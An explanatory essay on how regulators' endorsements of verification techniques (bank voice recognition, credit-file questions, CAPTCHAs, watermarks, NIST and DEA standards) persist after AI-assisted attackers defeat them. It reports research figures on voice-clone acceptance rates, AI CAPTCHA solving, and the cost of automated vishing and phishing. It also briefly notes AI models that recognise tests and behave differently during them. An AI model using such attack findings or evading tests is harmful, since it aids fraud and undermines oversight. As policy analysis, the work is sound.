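# When regulators endorse a verification technique that AI later defeats: lock-in, expiry, review and migration

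## Verification techniques and the rules that rely on them

A verification technique is a procedure for checking a claim about who somebody is, where a piece of content came from, or how a system will behave. Examples include passwords, fingerprint readers, digital signatures, watermark detectors and laboratory emissions tests. Governments and standards bodies often write particular techniques into their rules. They endorse a technique when they recommend it, certify products that use it, or order companies to adopt it. Adversaries look for ways around these techniques, lately with considerable help from artificial intelligence, and some succeed. The rule often stays the same and may go on requiring or rewarding a check that no longer stops them. Rule-makers therefore have to work out how to endorse a technique without tying everyone to it after it fails.

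When a customer phones a bank to reset a password, the caller claims to be the holder of a certain account. The bank is the verifier, which must accept or reject the claim. It relies on evidence, such as the answer to a question about an old loan, a code it has just texted to the number on file, or the sound of the caller's voice. An adversary is anyone who wants the bank to get the answer wrong. In August 2021, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint council of US bank regulators, issued guidance that covers such calls. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* gives examples of controls, including a one-time code to a known device, a call back to a known number, a video chat, and "biometric voice recognition", software that compares the caller's voice with a stored sample.

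A voice can persuade people even when no software verifies it. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior lawyer then confirmed the instruction. Fraudsters had sent the message and used AI to clone the lawyer's voice. Fideuram transferred €95 million abroad and later recovered more than half of it. The chairman seems to have treated the call as independent evidence for the message, although both came from the same fraudsters.

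### Three kinds of claim

The bank needs to verify who someone is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence for such claims into something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a security key) and something you are (a face or a fingerprint). The guidelines come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many later parts of this subject refer back to them.

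Other checks concern provenance, or where content came from. A newspaper, for example, may want to know whether a photograph came from a camera or an image generator. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) use "watermarking" only for methods that embed a detectable pattern in AI-generated content itself, not for metadata tags attached to the file or detectors run on content after the fact. The adversary's aim can also differ, since an impostor on the telephone wants the check to find a match, while someone passing off an AI-generated picture as a photograph wants the watermark detector to find nothing.

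Claims about behaviour predict what a system will do. For example, a laboratory runs a car on a test bench to infer what it will emit on the road, and researchers put an AI model through staged situations to infer how it will act with real users. The system under test may itself defeat the test, as when a manufacturer has programmed a car to run cleanly on the bench.

Each of these techniques assumes there is something an adversary cannot do without spending more money or effort than it is worth.

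| Technique | Claim | What the adversary must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a credit file | Identity | Find out the answers |
| Voice or face comparison | Identity | Imitate the likeness |
| Digital signature | Identity or provenance | Solve the mathematical problem behind the algorithm |
| Watermark | Provenance | Remove the mark, or forge it |
| Laboratory or safety test | Behaviour | Recognise the test and behave differently during it |

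The right-hand column lists facts about the world outside the technique, which can stop being true while the technique stays the same. If a thief copies a bank's loan records, a security question about an old loan still works as before, but the thief can now answer it. The FFIEC observed that breaches at banks and credit bureaus had already exposed customers' information, and advised that reliable methods generally do not depend on knowledge questions alone. Temoshok and colleagues similarly note that biometric characteristics are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. An inspector who examines only the equipment will therefore miss these changes.

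### What an error rate measures

Biometric software usually scores how closely a new sample resembles the stored one and accepts the sample if the score passes a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to accept the wrong person (a false acceptance) but more likely to reject the right one (a false rejection). Researchers like to quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, because it expresses a system's accuracy in one number.

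Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls in a month, 99,000 from real account holders and 1,000 from other people who give a customer's name but speak in their own voices. If the software has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, roughly the limits that Temoshok and colleagues set for biometric systems, it rejects 4,950 calls from real customers that month and lets in a stranger once every ten months on average. The bank is more likely to worry about annoying its customers than about letting in strangers.

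But the false acceptance rate applies only if the strangers speak in their own voices. The standard way to measure it is to collect samples from many people and compare each person's sample with everybody else's records, so nobody in the trial is trying to get in. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) calls this a "zero effort attack". It covers the risk from, say, a curious colleague or a stranger who finds a lost phone.

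In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker-verification model on a public collection of recordings and set its threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech per person. The model accepted 43.1% of the clones from the least successful program and 82.7% of those from the most successful. If the 1,000 strangers in the example had such clones, the bank would let in between 431 and 827 of them a month, and its official error rate would still be 0.01%. The researchers built the model themselves to a current design rather than testing a bank's product, so the percentages do not carry over to any particular call centre. Raising the threshold enough to stop most clones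 from the most successful program would also stop many customers, because those clones had an average similarity score of 0.679 and two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

An attacker does not even need a good imitation if the software accepts things that resemble nobody. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied this case. Write each sample as a list of $n$ features, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that every possible sample is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$. The classifier $f$ accepts some of these points, and they form its acceptance region:

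$$A_f = \{x \in [0,1]^n : f(x) = +1\}$$

The measured false acceptance rate is the share of other people's samples that land in $A_f$. But the probability that an attacker succeeds by submitting a random point is the volume of $A_f$. Suppose there is one feature, and all of the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's above it. A classifier that draws its line at 0.5 makes no errors in testing, but it accepts half of all random inputs.

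Real systems had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt 16 of them, pairing four kinds of data (face, voice, gait and touchscreen) with four kinds of classifier. In nine, the average acceptance region was larger than the equal error rate. In the worst case, a system with a 3% error rate accepted 78% of random inputs. To exploit the weakness, an attacker has to replace the data from the camera or microphone, which is called an injection attack. The usual test does not reveal the weakness, but it was fairly easy to fix. Adding suitable noise to the training data shrank the acceptance region below the false acceptance rate in 15 of the 16 systems.

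Testers can measure resistance to attack separately from accuracy, and some standards require this. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, runs a certification programme for biometric products. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) have separate entries for the false accept rate and for the rate at which a system accepts a presentation attack, in which an impostor shows a false face, voice or fingerprint to a genuine sensor. Temoshok and colleagues also separate the two. They require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the user, and recommend that presentation attacks succeed less than 7% of the time. The limit for attacks is 700 times the limit for chance matches, which gives some idea of how much harder attacks are to stop. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises,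 assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported, while the guidelines were being revised, that NIST was tightening the false match limit from one in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved. That change cuts the permitted rate of chance matches tenfold but does not limit presentation attacks.

An attack test covers only the attacks that the testers thought to include. Hong and colleagues also tested a detector meant to tell cloned speech from real speech. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on clones from the programs that had supplied its training data, and 24.84% on a small set of recordings that included clones from eight newer systems. The same gap exists outside biometrics. When Fábrega and colleagues catalogued the properties that policy documents ask of watermarks and similar tools, they listed "honest robustness" and "adversarial robustness" separately. A watermark can easily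 survive ordinary compression but vanish when someone tries to remove it.

### From guidance to mandate

Official endorsements of a technique vary widely in force. The 2021 bank guidance is close to the weakest kind. The FFIEC stated that it was imposing no new regulatory requirements and warned that the controls it listed might become less effective over time. But it also told banks that applying the guidance's principles could support alignment with safety and soundness standards, which are binding, so compliance officers will probably pay some attention to the listed controls.

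A voluntary standard goes further by specifying how to carry out a technique or test in enough detail for a buyer to write it into a contract. Certification adds an outside body that checks a product or service against the standard and vouches for the result. The Kantara Initiative, for instance, certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines. Biometric Update reported in *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* that Kantara published its criteria for the new authentication volume just under a year after NIST issued it. Certification can therefore lag behind the latest standard, which may itself be behind attackers' current methods.

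A safe harbour is a rule that treats those who use a named technique as compliant, or shields them from liability. The European Union's version is the presumption of conformity, which attaches to harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write to support a particular law. Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires authorities to presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards that cover them (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. If a standard contained a test that adversaries had since learned to pass, a company could still rely on the standard, and the regulator would have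 to show that the company's system did not comply.

NIST's 2025 guidelines (Temoshok et al.) require covered systems that use facial recognition to detect presentation attacks. They allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device, because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", and they forbid voice comparison entirely. In 2021 the FFIEC, another US authority, had given voice recognition as an example of stronger authentication. The two texts do not conflict in law, because NIST's covers people who log in to government systems over a network and the FFIEC's was about banks. But neither requires a bank that adopted voice recognition to give it up.

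Fábrega and colleagues collected 49 US and EU policy documents on AI-generated content, dating from 2022 to the start of 2025, and graded what each called for on a scale from suggestion to legal mandate. The documents covered much of that scale. Forty-three were bills or laws, and only seven of those had passed.

### What each body can bind

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops minimum requirements for federal information systems. These apply to national security systems only with the approval of the officials in charge of them, and private organisations can choose whether to follow NIST's guidelines. The same document can therefore be nearly binding on a federal agency, voluntary for a bank, and the basis for certifying a company that sells identity checks. The document changes slowly. The July 2025 revision was the first major one since 2017 and, by NIST's account, took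 almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Among other changes, it added controls against injection attacks and deepfakes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, cannot compel anyone to follow its standards. They gain force when someone with authority cites them. For example, Temoshok and colleagues require testers to measure biometric performance by an ISO method, which makes a voluntary standard apply to US federal agencies. It therefore matters a good deal whether a citation covers later editions or only the old one.

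In Europe, different bodies write standards and give them legal effect. According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislation since 1985 has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The main drafters are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, whose members are national standards bodies. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the sequence for AI: the Commission requests standards, CEN and CENELEC draft them, and the presumption of conformity arises once the EU's Official Journal publishes their references.

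Under *Article 41* of the AI Act, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if certain conditions hold, and a system that follows them enjoys the same presumption. Otherwise, a change needs both the Commission and the standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC may replace a failing test in one of their standards, but a company that follows the new text gains no presumption from it until the Commission publishes the new version's reference in the Official Journal.

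## What it means for a technique to be defeated

A verification technique is defeated once realistic adversaries can pass or evade it and the result is worth the time and money it takes them. Realistic adversaries are the people who want to get past that particular check, with the money and skill such people typically have. The definition considers time and money because someone with unlimited amounts of both could get past almost any check.

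A technique can suffer several kinds of setback without being defeated. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to build an exploit that bypassed two-factor login in a popular web administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), Google disclosed the flaw to the vendor and a patch followed. The flaw was in one product and did not weaken two-factor login in others.

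One successful fraud is also weak evidence that a technique has been defeated. The €95 million transfer from Fideuram shows how much fraudsters can steal from a well-chosen victim with a cloned voice, but not how many other people they tried or what the attempts cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose dog's name unlocks the account. A thief may occasionally get into an account this way, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

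A weakness can also be real but too expensive to exploit. *COGNITION* (2025) priced AI attacks on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. The types that AI had broken cost less than 10 cents per success. The models could sometimes solve six harder types, but at ten to a hundred times the cost, which few attackers would want to pay in bulk.

### Four routes to defeat

Sometimes the assumption behind a technique turns out to be false. Picture puzzles assume that recognising images is hard for bots and easy for people. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) tested this on Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service. The researchers ran two free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop, without training them on the puzzles, and passed 92.6% of 500 sessions. The models solved only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other, so the pass rate for whole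 sessions was presumably higher because reCAPTCHA allows another try after a mistake. They also beat reCAPTCHA by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain language, without any code. Similarly, a fast solution to the mathematical problem behind a digital signature would disprove the assumption that the problem is hard to solve.

An attacker can also bypass a check. The newer reCAPTCHA v3 usually shows no puzzle and scores each visit on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial solving services, which had a 100% success rate on puzzles, averaged 23% on v3. But AI agents that v3 had rejected got through, without being retrained to act more like people, when the researchers ran them in a normal Chrome browser with an established Google account. Injection attacks bypass face checks in a similar way. Romero-Moreno's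 *The enforced technical mandate* argues that these attacks turn defences against masks and other physical fakes into "a legacy control".

Passwords and personal questions fail when the secret leaks. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to let people download tax records through a web service called Get Transcript if they could answer several personal questions. Thieves got the answers elsewhere and used them to get in. In two reviews, the IRS (2015) counted about 334,000 suspicious attempts that passed and 281,000 that failed. With a success rate of 54% for suspicious attempts, the questions gave little protection, though the true rate is uncertain because the agency acknowledged that some of the later cases may have been genuine taxpayers.

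Finally, an attack that was always possible may become cheap. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* separated scalable attacks, in which reaching twice as many people adds little to the cost, from attacks that need fresh work for each victim. It put tailored phishing messages in the second group, along with looking up someone's high school to answer a security question. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that AI models can now write a phishing message tailored to a person's public social media data for between $0.002 and $0.004. A technique that was safe only because researching each victim took a human an hour may no longer be safe.

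### When an attack pays

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ the value the attacker gains from a success and $c$ the cost of an attempt. An attacker who wants money will carry on only if

$$p \times V > c$$

The left side is the average gain per attempt, including failed attempts. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* sets out this condition and stresses that the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

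Suppose a bank's telephone check stops 98% of impostors, so an impostor's chance of success, $p$, is 0.02, and getting into an account is worth $1,000 on average. An attempt then brings in $20 on average. If a skilled impostor needs several hours to prepare, at a cost of $200, the attack loses money. If AI does the same work equally well for $2, the attack makes an average profit of $18.

| | $c$ = $200 | $c$ = $2 |
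|---|---|---|
| Average gain per attempt | $20 | $20 |
| Profit or loss per attempt | −$180 | +$18 |
| Result of 10,000 attempts | −$1.8 million | +$180,000 |
| Smallest account worth attacking | $10,000 | $100 |

The attack becomes profitable when its cost falls below $20. The check still stops 98 out of 100 impostors, so even a laboratory that measured the check's resistance to attack every year would miss the defeat.

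AI may not cut every part of the cost, though. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* notes that thieves can use a mule only once or twice. If mules accounted for $30 of the original $200, and AI cut all the other costs to zero, the attack in the example would still lose $10 per attempt.

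Some experiments give real values for $p$ and $c$. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system that telephones people and tries to talk them into revealing sensitive information, at an estimated cost to the attacker of $0.39 per call. It succeeded with 33% of the participants who knew the risks well and 77% of those who had not been alerted. At 33%, the attacker breaks even if each success is worth $1.18. Participants in an experiment are probably easier to fool than people who pick up the phone at home, but even if only one call in a thousand worked, the attacker would break even at $390 per success.

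### What AI contributes

AI helps attackers imitate people, search for weaknesses and work at scale. Imitation mostly raises $p$, as voice cloning did in the experiment by Hong and colleagues.

Searching for weaknesses used to require scarce experts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI system, ARTEMIS, on work that companies pay professionals to do: breaking into their networks and reporting the flaws. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour, or $37,876 for a year of 40-hour weeks, while the average US tester earned $125,034 a year. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI models attacked a practice network for about $3 per confirmed weakness. A junior human tester would have cost roughly 10 to 21 times as much in total, but the network was designed to be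 vulnerable, which makes the AI models look better.

Cheap searching for flaws matters most for systems that nobody used to bother attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that an attacker has to recover the cost of finding a flaw from the people it affects. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so human attackers have concentrated on popular programs. A small bank with an unusual login system may have been safer for this reason without knowing it.

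Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers have had to choose between a careful attack on a few victims and a crude attack on millions, and expect AI to make careful attacks on millions possible. Evidence from crime fits this but is hard to interpret. INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The number probably comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports Chainalysis's finding that scams with payment links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for the rest. Those figures are revenue, not profit. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the scams with AI links made about nine times as many transfers a day. But AI may not be the cause of these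 differences, because large, well-run gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools.

Total losses are also hard to attribute to AI. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that the FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, but that total covers fraud with and without AI. The prices per attempt from the experiments are better evidence that $c$ has fallen.

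### Hard cases

If a check wrongly accepts one attempt in a thousand and attempts are free, any prize makes an attack worthwhile. If the attempts are also independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting in at least once in 1,000 tries. The usual remedy is to limit the tries. NIST generally allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. For biometrics, it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after five consecutive failures, or after ten if the system also detects presentation attacks well enough. With only five tries, the attacker in this example would get in about 0.5% of the time.

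But such limits apply to each account separately. Someone who makes one attempt on each of a million accounts can expect to open about 1,000 of them. A limit therefore stops a thief who wants one person's account, but not one who will take anybody's. NIST's rule that a biometric must be used with a physical device helps here, because each attempt then requires a stolen phone or key.

Other breaks are feasible only for governments. The example with the best cost estimate comes from encryption rather than verification. Many servers agree on secret keys by a method that relies on a very large prime number, and many of them used the same few primes. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a nation-state could break a 1024-bit prime, and that breaking one particular prime would expose connections to 66% of virtual private network servers. *NSA in P/poly*,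 by the computer scientist Aaronson, puts the cost at a few hundred million dollars per prime with special-purpose hardware. No fraudster would pay that to read shoppers' card numbers, but an intelligence agency might well pay it to read diplomats' messages. The method was therefore defeated for the diplomats but not for the shoppers, even though both may have been using the same standard. To judge whether a technique has failed, a rule-maker has to decide which adversary the rule is meant to stop.

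Picture puzzles raise a different difficulty because they still stop some attackers. Solving services charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles, according to Ousat and colleagues, so a puzzle adds at most half a cent to the cost of an attempt. A puzzle therefore puts off spammers who earn less than the fee per message, and anyone too careless to sign up with a service. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords in bulk, which found that 65% of attacks used solving services together with proxies that disguise the source of the traffic. The other 35% apparently didn't use both, and a puzzle may have stopped some of those.

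The puzzles are still defeated as evidence that a visitor is human. A website might reasonably keep them as a small obstacle if its real customers will put up with them, but only in addition to a better check. Some sites, described by Sivakorn and Gottlieb, rely on reCAPTCHA v3 and fall back on a picture puzzle when the score is inconclusive, so they give the most suspicious visitors a check that bots can pass.

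### From defeat to withdrawal

The fact that adversaries have defeated a technique justifies the authorities in withdrawing it only if something better is available to the same users. People who argue for withdrawal often leave this premise unstated.

US agencies argued over this premise after the theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Several agencies were checking the identity of applicants for benefits and services by asking them questions drawn from their credit files. NIST guidance issued that year effectively prohibited the questions for sensitive uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six agencies in *Data Protection* (2019) and found that only two had eliminated the questions. It recommended that the other four make plans to stop. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused on behalf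 of its Medicare and Medicaid agency because it did not consider the alternatives feasible for the people the agency served. HHS's reasons, as reported in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2019), were that some rural users lived too far away to visit in person and some people had no mobile phone.

The IRS's experience supports HHS's point. When the IRS reopened Get Transcript, it required users to have an email address, a phone that could receive texts, and details of a credit card or certain loans (IRS, 2016). This was probably a stronger check, but people without a mobile phone could not use it.

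GAO replied that various alternatives existed. For instance, an agency can mail a code to the applicant's home, which is slow but needs no phone. The IRS had shut down Get Transcript in May 2015, long before the replacement was ready, and taxpayers could still get their records in other ways. So the better option doesn't have to be online or the same for everyone. In October 2023, HHS gave GAO a plan for phasing out the questions. This does not prove that HHS could have done so in 2019, since NIST had published more guidance on alternatives in the meantime.

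The objection from HHS also leaves out some of the people at risk. A thief can use stolen answers to impersonate someone who has never visited the website, so keeping the questions also puts at risk people who do not need them. An agency cannot easily reserve the questions for people without phones, because a thief can claim not to have one.

NIST accepts that some weak methods "remain necessary for some government-to-public applications", and still permits codes sent by text message under certain conditions. An authority that learns a technique has been defeated can therefore immediately stop treating it as sufficient, and require a second check wherever users can manage one. It has to find out who would have no other means of access before it bans the technique outright.

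## How a rule keeps a technique after it has failed

An authority may leave an endorsement in force for years after learning that adversaries have defeated the technique, even when a better one is available. This is called lock-in, and it happens because changing the endorsement is expensive or slow, or because no one is responsible for changing it.

One way to tell lock-in from delay is to ask what would happen if everyone involved carried on with what they are doing now. The technique is locked in if its endorsement would continue indefinitely, but if the endorsement would end because somebody is already replacing it, the authority is only slow. The IRS, for example, was slow. It took until 2016 to reopen Get Transcript, but in the meantime it had stopped relying on the questions for that service and was working on a replacement.

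Economists use "lock-in" for cases where a market stays with a technology even though no rule requires it. In 1985 Paul David described how the QWERTY keyboard layout outlasted the early typewriters that gave rise to it. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 model that when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, a few chance choices early on can lead the whole market to adopt one of them, even if it is the worse one.

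A law can keep a technique in use even if all its users want to abandon it. The QWERTY keyboard, by contrast, has stayed in use without any law requiring it. When it is unclear whether a rule is keeping a technique in use, a useful test is whether users would drop the technique if the rule were repealed. If they would keep using it anyway because of habit and installed equipment, repealing the rule is only part of the remedy.

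### Citations fixed to one edition

A regulation often requires a technique by citing a technical standard that describes it. US agencies call this incorporation by reference, and it gives the cited document the force of law. The agency must state the document's title, date and edition, according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of its regulations. The result is a static reference, which covers only the cited edition of the standard: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, title 1, part 51, 2018).

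A regulation's citation of a standard does not automatically follow later editions. This is reasonable, because otherwise whoever writes the standard could change the law without the agency's agreement or any public comment. But it also means the agency has to amend its regulation to adopt even an obvious improvement.

The EU's presumption of conformity is also tied to dated editions, because the Official Journal lists harmonised standards by number and year. A company that follows a listed edition keeps the presumption until the Commission withdraws the reference, even after a newer edition appears.

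The US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, show how old these citations can become. *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), an interim rule from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), first allowed doctors to sign them electronically. A doctor proves their identity to an approved company, which issues a credential. To sign a prescription, the doctor needs two of three things: a secret such as a password, a biometric, and a separate device.

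eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) gives the rules as they stood in August 2026, and eCFR's *Incorporation by reference* gives the list of cited documents as of June 2026. NIST wrote all the documents, and has since published later editions of those that apply to prescriptions.

| Subject | Edition the rule cites | A later edition | Wording of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the doctor's identity | Draft SP 800-63-1 (2008) | SP 800-63-4 (2025) | Level 3 "or above" |
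| Cryptographic devices and software | FIPS 140-2 (2001) | FIPS 140-3 (2019) | "At least" Level 1 |
| Digital signatures | FIPS 186-3 (2009) | FIPS 186-5 (2023) | "Must comply" |
| Hash functions, which condense a record before signing | FIPS 180-3 (2008) | FIPS 180-4 (2015) | "Must comply" |
| Capture of biometric samples | SP 800-76-1 (2007) | SP 800-76-2 (2013) | "Must conform" |

DEA's rule on electronic prescriptions still cites a December 2008 NIST draft for proof of identity. The citation covers only that draft, so NIST's 2025 ban on using credit-file questions to prove identity did not become part of the rule. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2020) equated the draft's Level 3 with a level in NIST's 2017 edition, but DEA was only asking for comments and did not change the regulation.

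Rules worded "at least" or "or above" in the last column of the table let companies use better techniques but continue to accept the old ones. An exact citation can keep a better technique out. For example, FIPS 186-3 does not contain the signature algorithms that NIST has since approved to withstand quantum computers, so software that signed prescriptions only with one of those algorithms would seem to break the rule that cites it. Prescriptions from software that breaks the rule are not valid.

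Some numbers in the regulation are also out of date. It allows a biometric system a false match rate of up to one in 1,000, ten times the maximum in NIST's 2025 guidelines, and it sets no limit for presentation attacks.

None of this proves that anyone has defeated the checks on electronic prescriptions. An impostor with a copy of a doctor's fingerprint would still need the doctor's password or device. So the prescription rules are good evidence that static references go out of date, but weaker evidence of lock-in, which requires that a technique has been defeated.

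### How slowly an agency amends its rules

Congress tried to make DEA update the regulation's biometric requirements. A law of October 2018 gave the Attorney General, who had delegated the job to DEA, one year to do it. In April 2020, six months after the deadline, DEA reopened the rule for comments and said it expected to issue a final version. More than six years later, the subpart on prescriptions still carried its 2010 source note, and the false match limit was still one in 1,000.

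Another DEA rule gives some idea of how long an amendment takes. Pharmacies and distributors order the most tightly controlled drugs through a separate electronic system, which DEA also regulates under part 1311. To enrol, they had to post notarized paper applications. DEA (2025) moved enrolment online. The agency proposed the change in February 2023, received eight comments, and published the final rule 32 months later, when the new system had already been running for almost ten months. One commenter asked DEA to adopt the assurance levels in NIST's newer guidelines. DEA replied that it might do so in future, and the final rule left the list of cited editions in part 1311 unchanged.

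DEA has completed a much larger rulemaking in less time, so procedure alone does not explain the wait. It proposed new rules for prescribing by video and telephone in January 2025, received 6,475 comments, and published *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) in December 2026, less than two years later. That rule amends four parts of the agency's regulations, but not part 1311. DEA presumably had stronger reasons to finish it, since temporary permissions that many patients depended on were due to expire.

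Dividing the work between agencies makes this worse. NIST can publish a new edition but cannot amend the DEA regulation that cites the old one. DEA can amend it, but does not specialize in studying attacks on identity checks. The regulation can therefore keep citing an outdated edition even when both agencies do their jobs competently.

### Certification, liability and suppliers

Companies that might want to replace a technique voluntarily also face costs. Under the 2010 rule, an independent auditor or certification body must examine prescription software before doctors can use it, and again every two years, or sooner if the company alters a function that the rule covers. A company that improves its signing method therefore brings forward its next audit. DEA had proposed annual audits but changed the interval to two years after commenters objected. The longer interval lowers the routine cost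 but makes an unscheduled change relatively more expensive.

A safe harbour can remove a company's reason to replace a defeated technique. Suppose fraudsters who have defeated a named technique steal $5 million a year through one company, $1 million from the company and $4 million from its customers. The rule protects the company from its customers' claims as long as it uses the named technique. A better technique would halve both losses but cost the company an extra $800,000 a year. The company would spend that $800,000 to save $500,000 of its own money, so it has no financial reason to switch, even though its customers would save $2 million.

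| | Company's saving on its own losses | Change in what it owes customers | Extra cost | Net result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule shields users of both techniques | $0.5 million | None | $0.8 million | −$0.3 million |
| Rule shields only users of the old technique | $0.5 million | Rises by $2 million | $0.8 million | −$2.3 million |
| No safe harbour | $0.5 million | Falls by $2 million | $0.8 million | +$1.7 million |

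Switching would prevent $2.5 million of fraud at a cost of $800,000, but the company switches only if there is no safe harbour. The example assumes that customers who are free to claim always recover their losses, which overstates how often they would. The middle row is the worst case because the company loses its protection by adopting the better technique. A static reference can produce this result because the law names the old edition and not the new one.

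Suppliers of a defeated technique also have a motive to defend the rule, because they lose money if it changes. They tend to be well informed and easy to organise, while future victims of fraud do not know that they will be victims. But companies that sell replacements have the opposite motive and may be just as well organised. Whether suppliers have kept a rule in place needs to be established in each case.

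### How federal agencies came to depend on credit files

A credit bureau keeps records of people's loans, addresses and accounts. To check an applicant's identity, an agency or its contractor sends the person's details to the bureau, which generates multiple-choice questions from the file. The applicant may have to pick out their mortgage lender, the type of car they financed or a former address. The method appealed to agencies that were putting services online because it needed no equipment and worked for people the agency had never met. The Social Security Administration (SSA), for example, used the questions to check people opening accounts on its My Social Security website. According to GAO, the agencies assumed that only the true owner of an identity would know the answers.

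The attack on Get Transcript showed by 2015 that the assumption was false. NIST, the body responsible for technical advice, published its restriction in June 2017, before Equifax announced that September that personal data on more than 140 million people had been stolen. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what followed.

By the time of GAO's audit in May 2019, two agencies had dropped the questions: the IRS and the General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, the government's shared login service. Four still used them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had alternatives for part of its process. SSA and the Postal Service intended to reduce or end their use but had no specific plans, and the Medicare and Medicaid agency did not intend to stop. Officials cited high costs as well as the problem of people without phones.

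GAO also criticized the agencies responsible for guiding the others. NIST had not explained which alternatives suited which users, although its officials considered their guidance comprehensive. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees information security across the government, had not required agencies to report their progress. An agency that ignored the restriction therefore had no specific body to answer to until GAO's review.

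Besides asking the four agencies for plans, GAO recommended that NIST add practical guidance and that OMB require progress reports. It now lists all six recommendations as implemented. But for SSA, Veterans Affairs and Medicare, "implemented" means that the agency produced a plan. Only the Postal Service's entry describes a working replacement, for a service that shows people images of their incoming mail. The Medicare plan came more than six years after NIST's restriction. A plan to stop using a technique does not end the exposure period, which runs from when the technique is defeated until people no longer rely on it.

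NIST went further in July 2025. The volume of its guidelines on proving identity, by Temoshok and colleagues, forbids knowledge-based questions for identity verification altogether. One permitted alternative uses much the same financial records more safely. The verifier arranges a tiny payment to the applicant's bank account, and the applicant reports the amount. A thief with a stolen list of someone's accounts knows that the account exists but cannot see the payment without getting into the account.

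### Rules that still require the questions

Five months after NIST's ban, the IRS renewed a requirement for these questions. Taxpayers sign Form 8879 to authorise a professional preparer to file their return electronically. If a taxpayer signs the form electronically and remotely, the preparer's software must verify the taxpayer's identity. According to IRS guidance that was still online in July 2026, a credit bureau generates the questions from the taxpayer's credit report.

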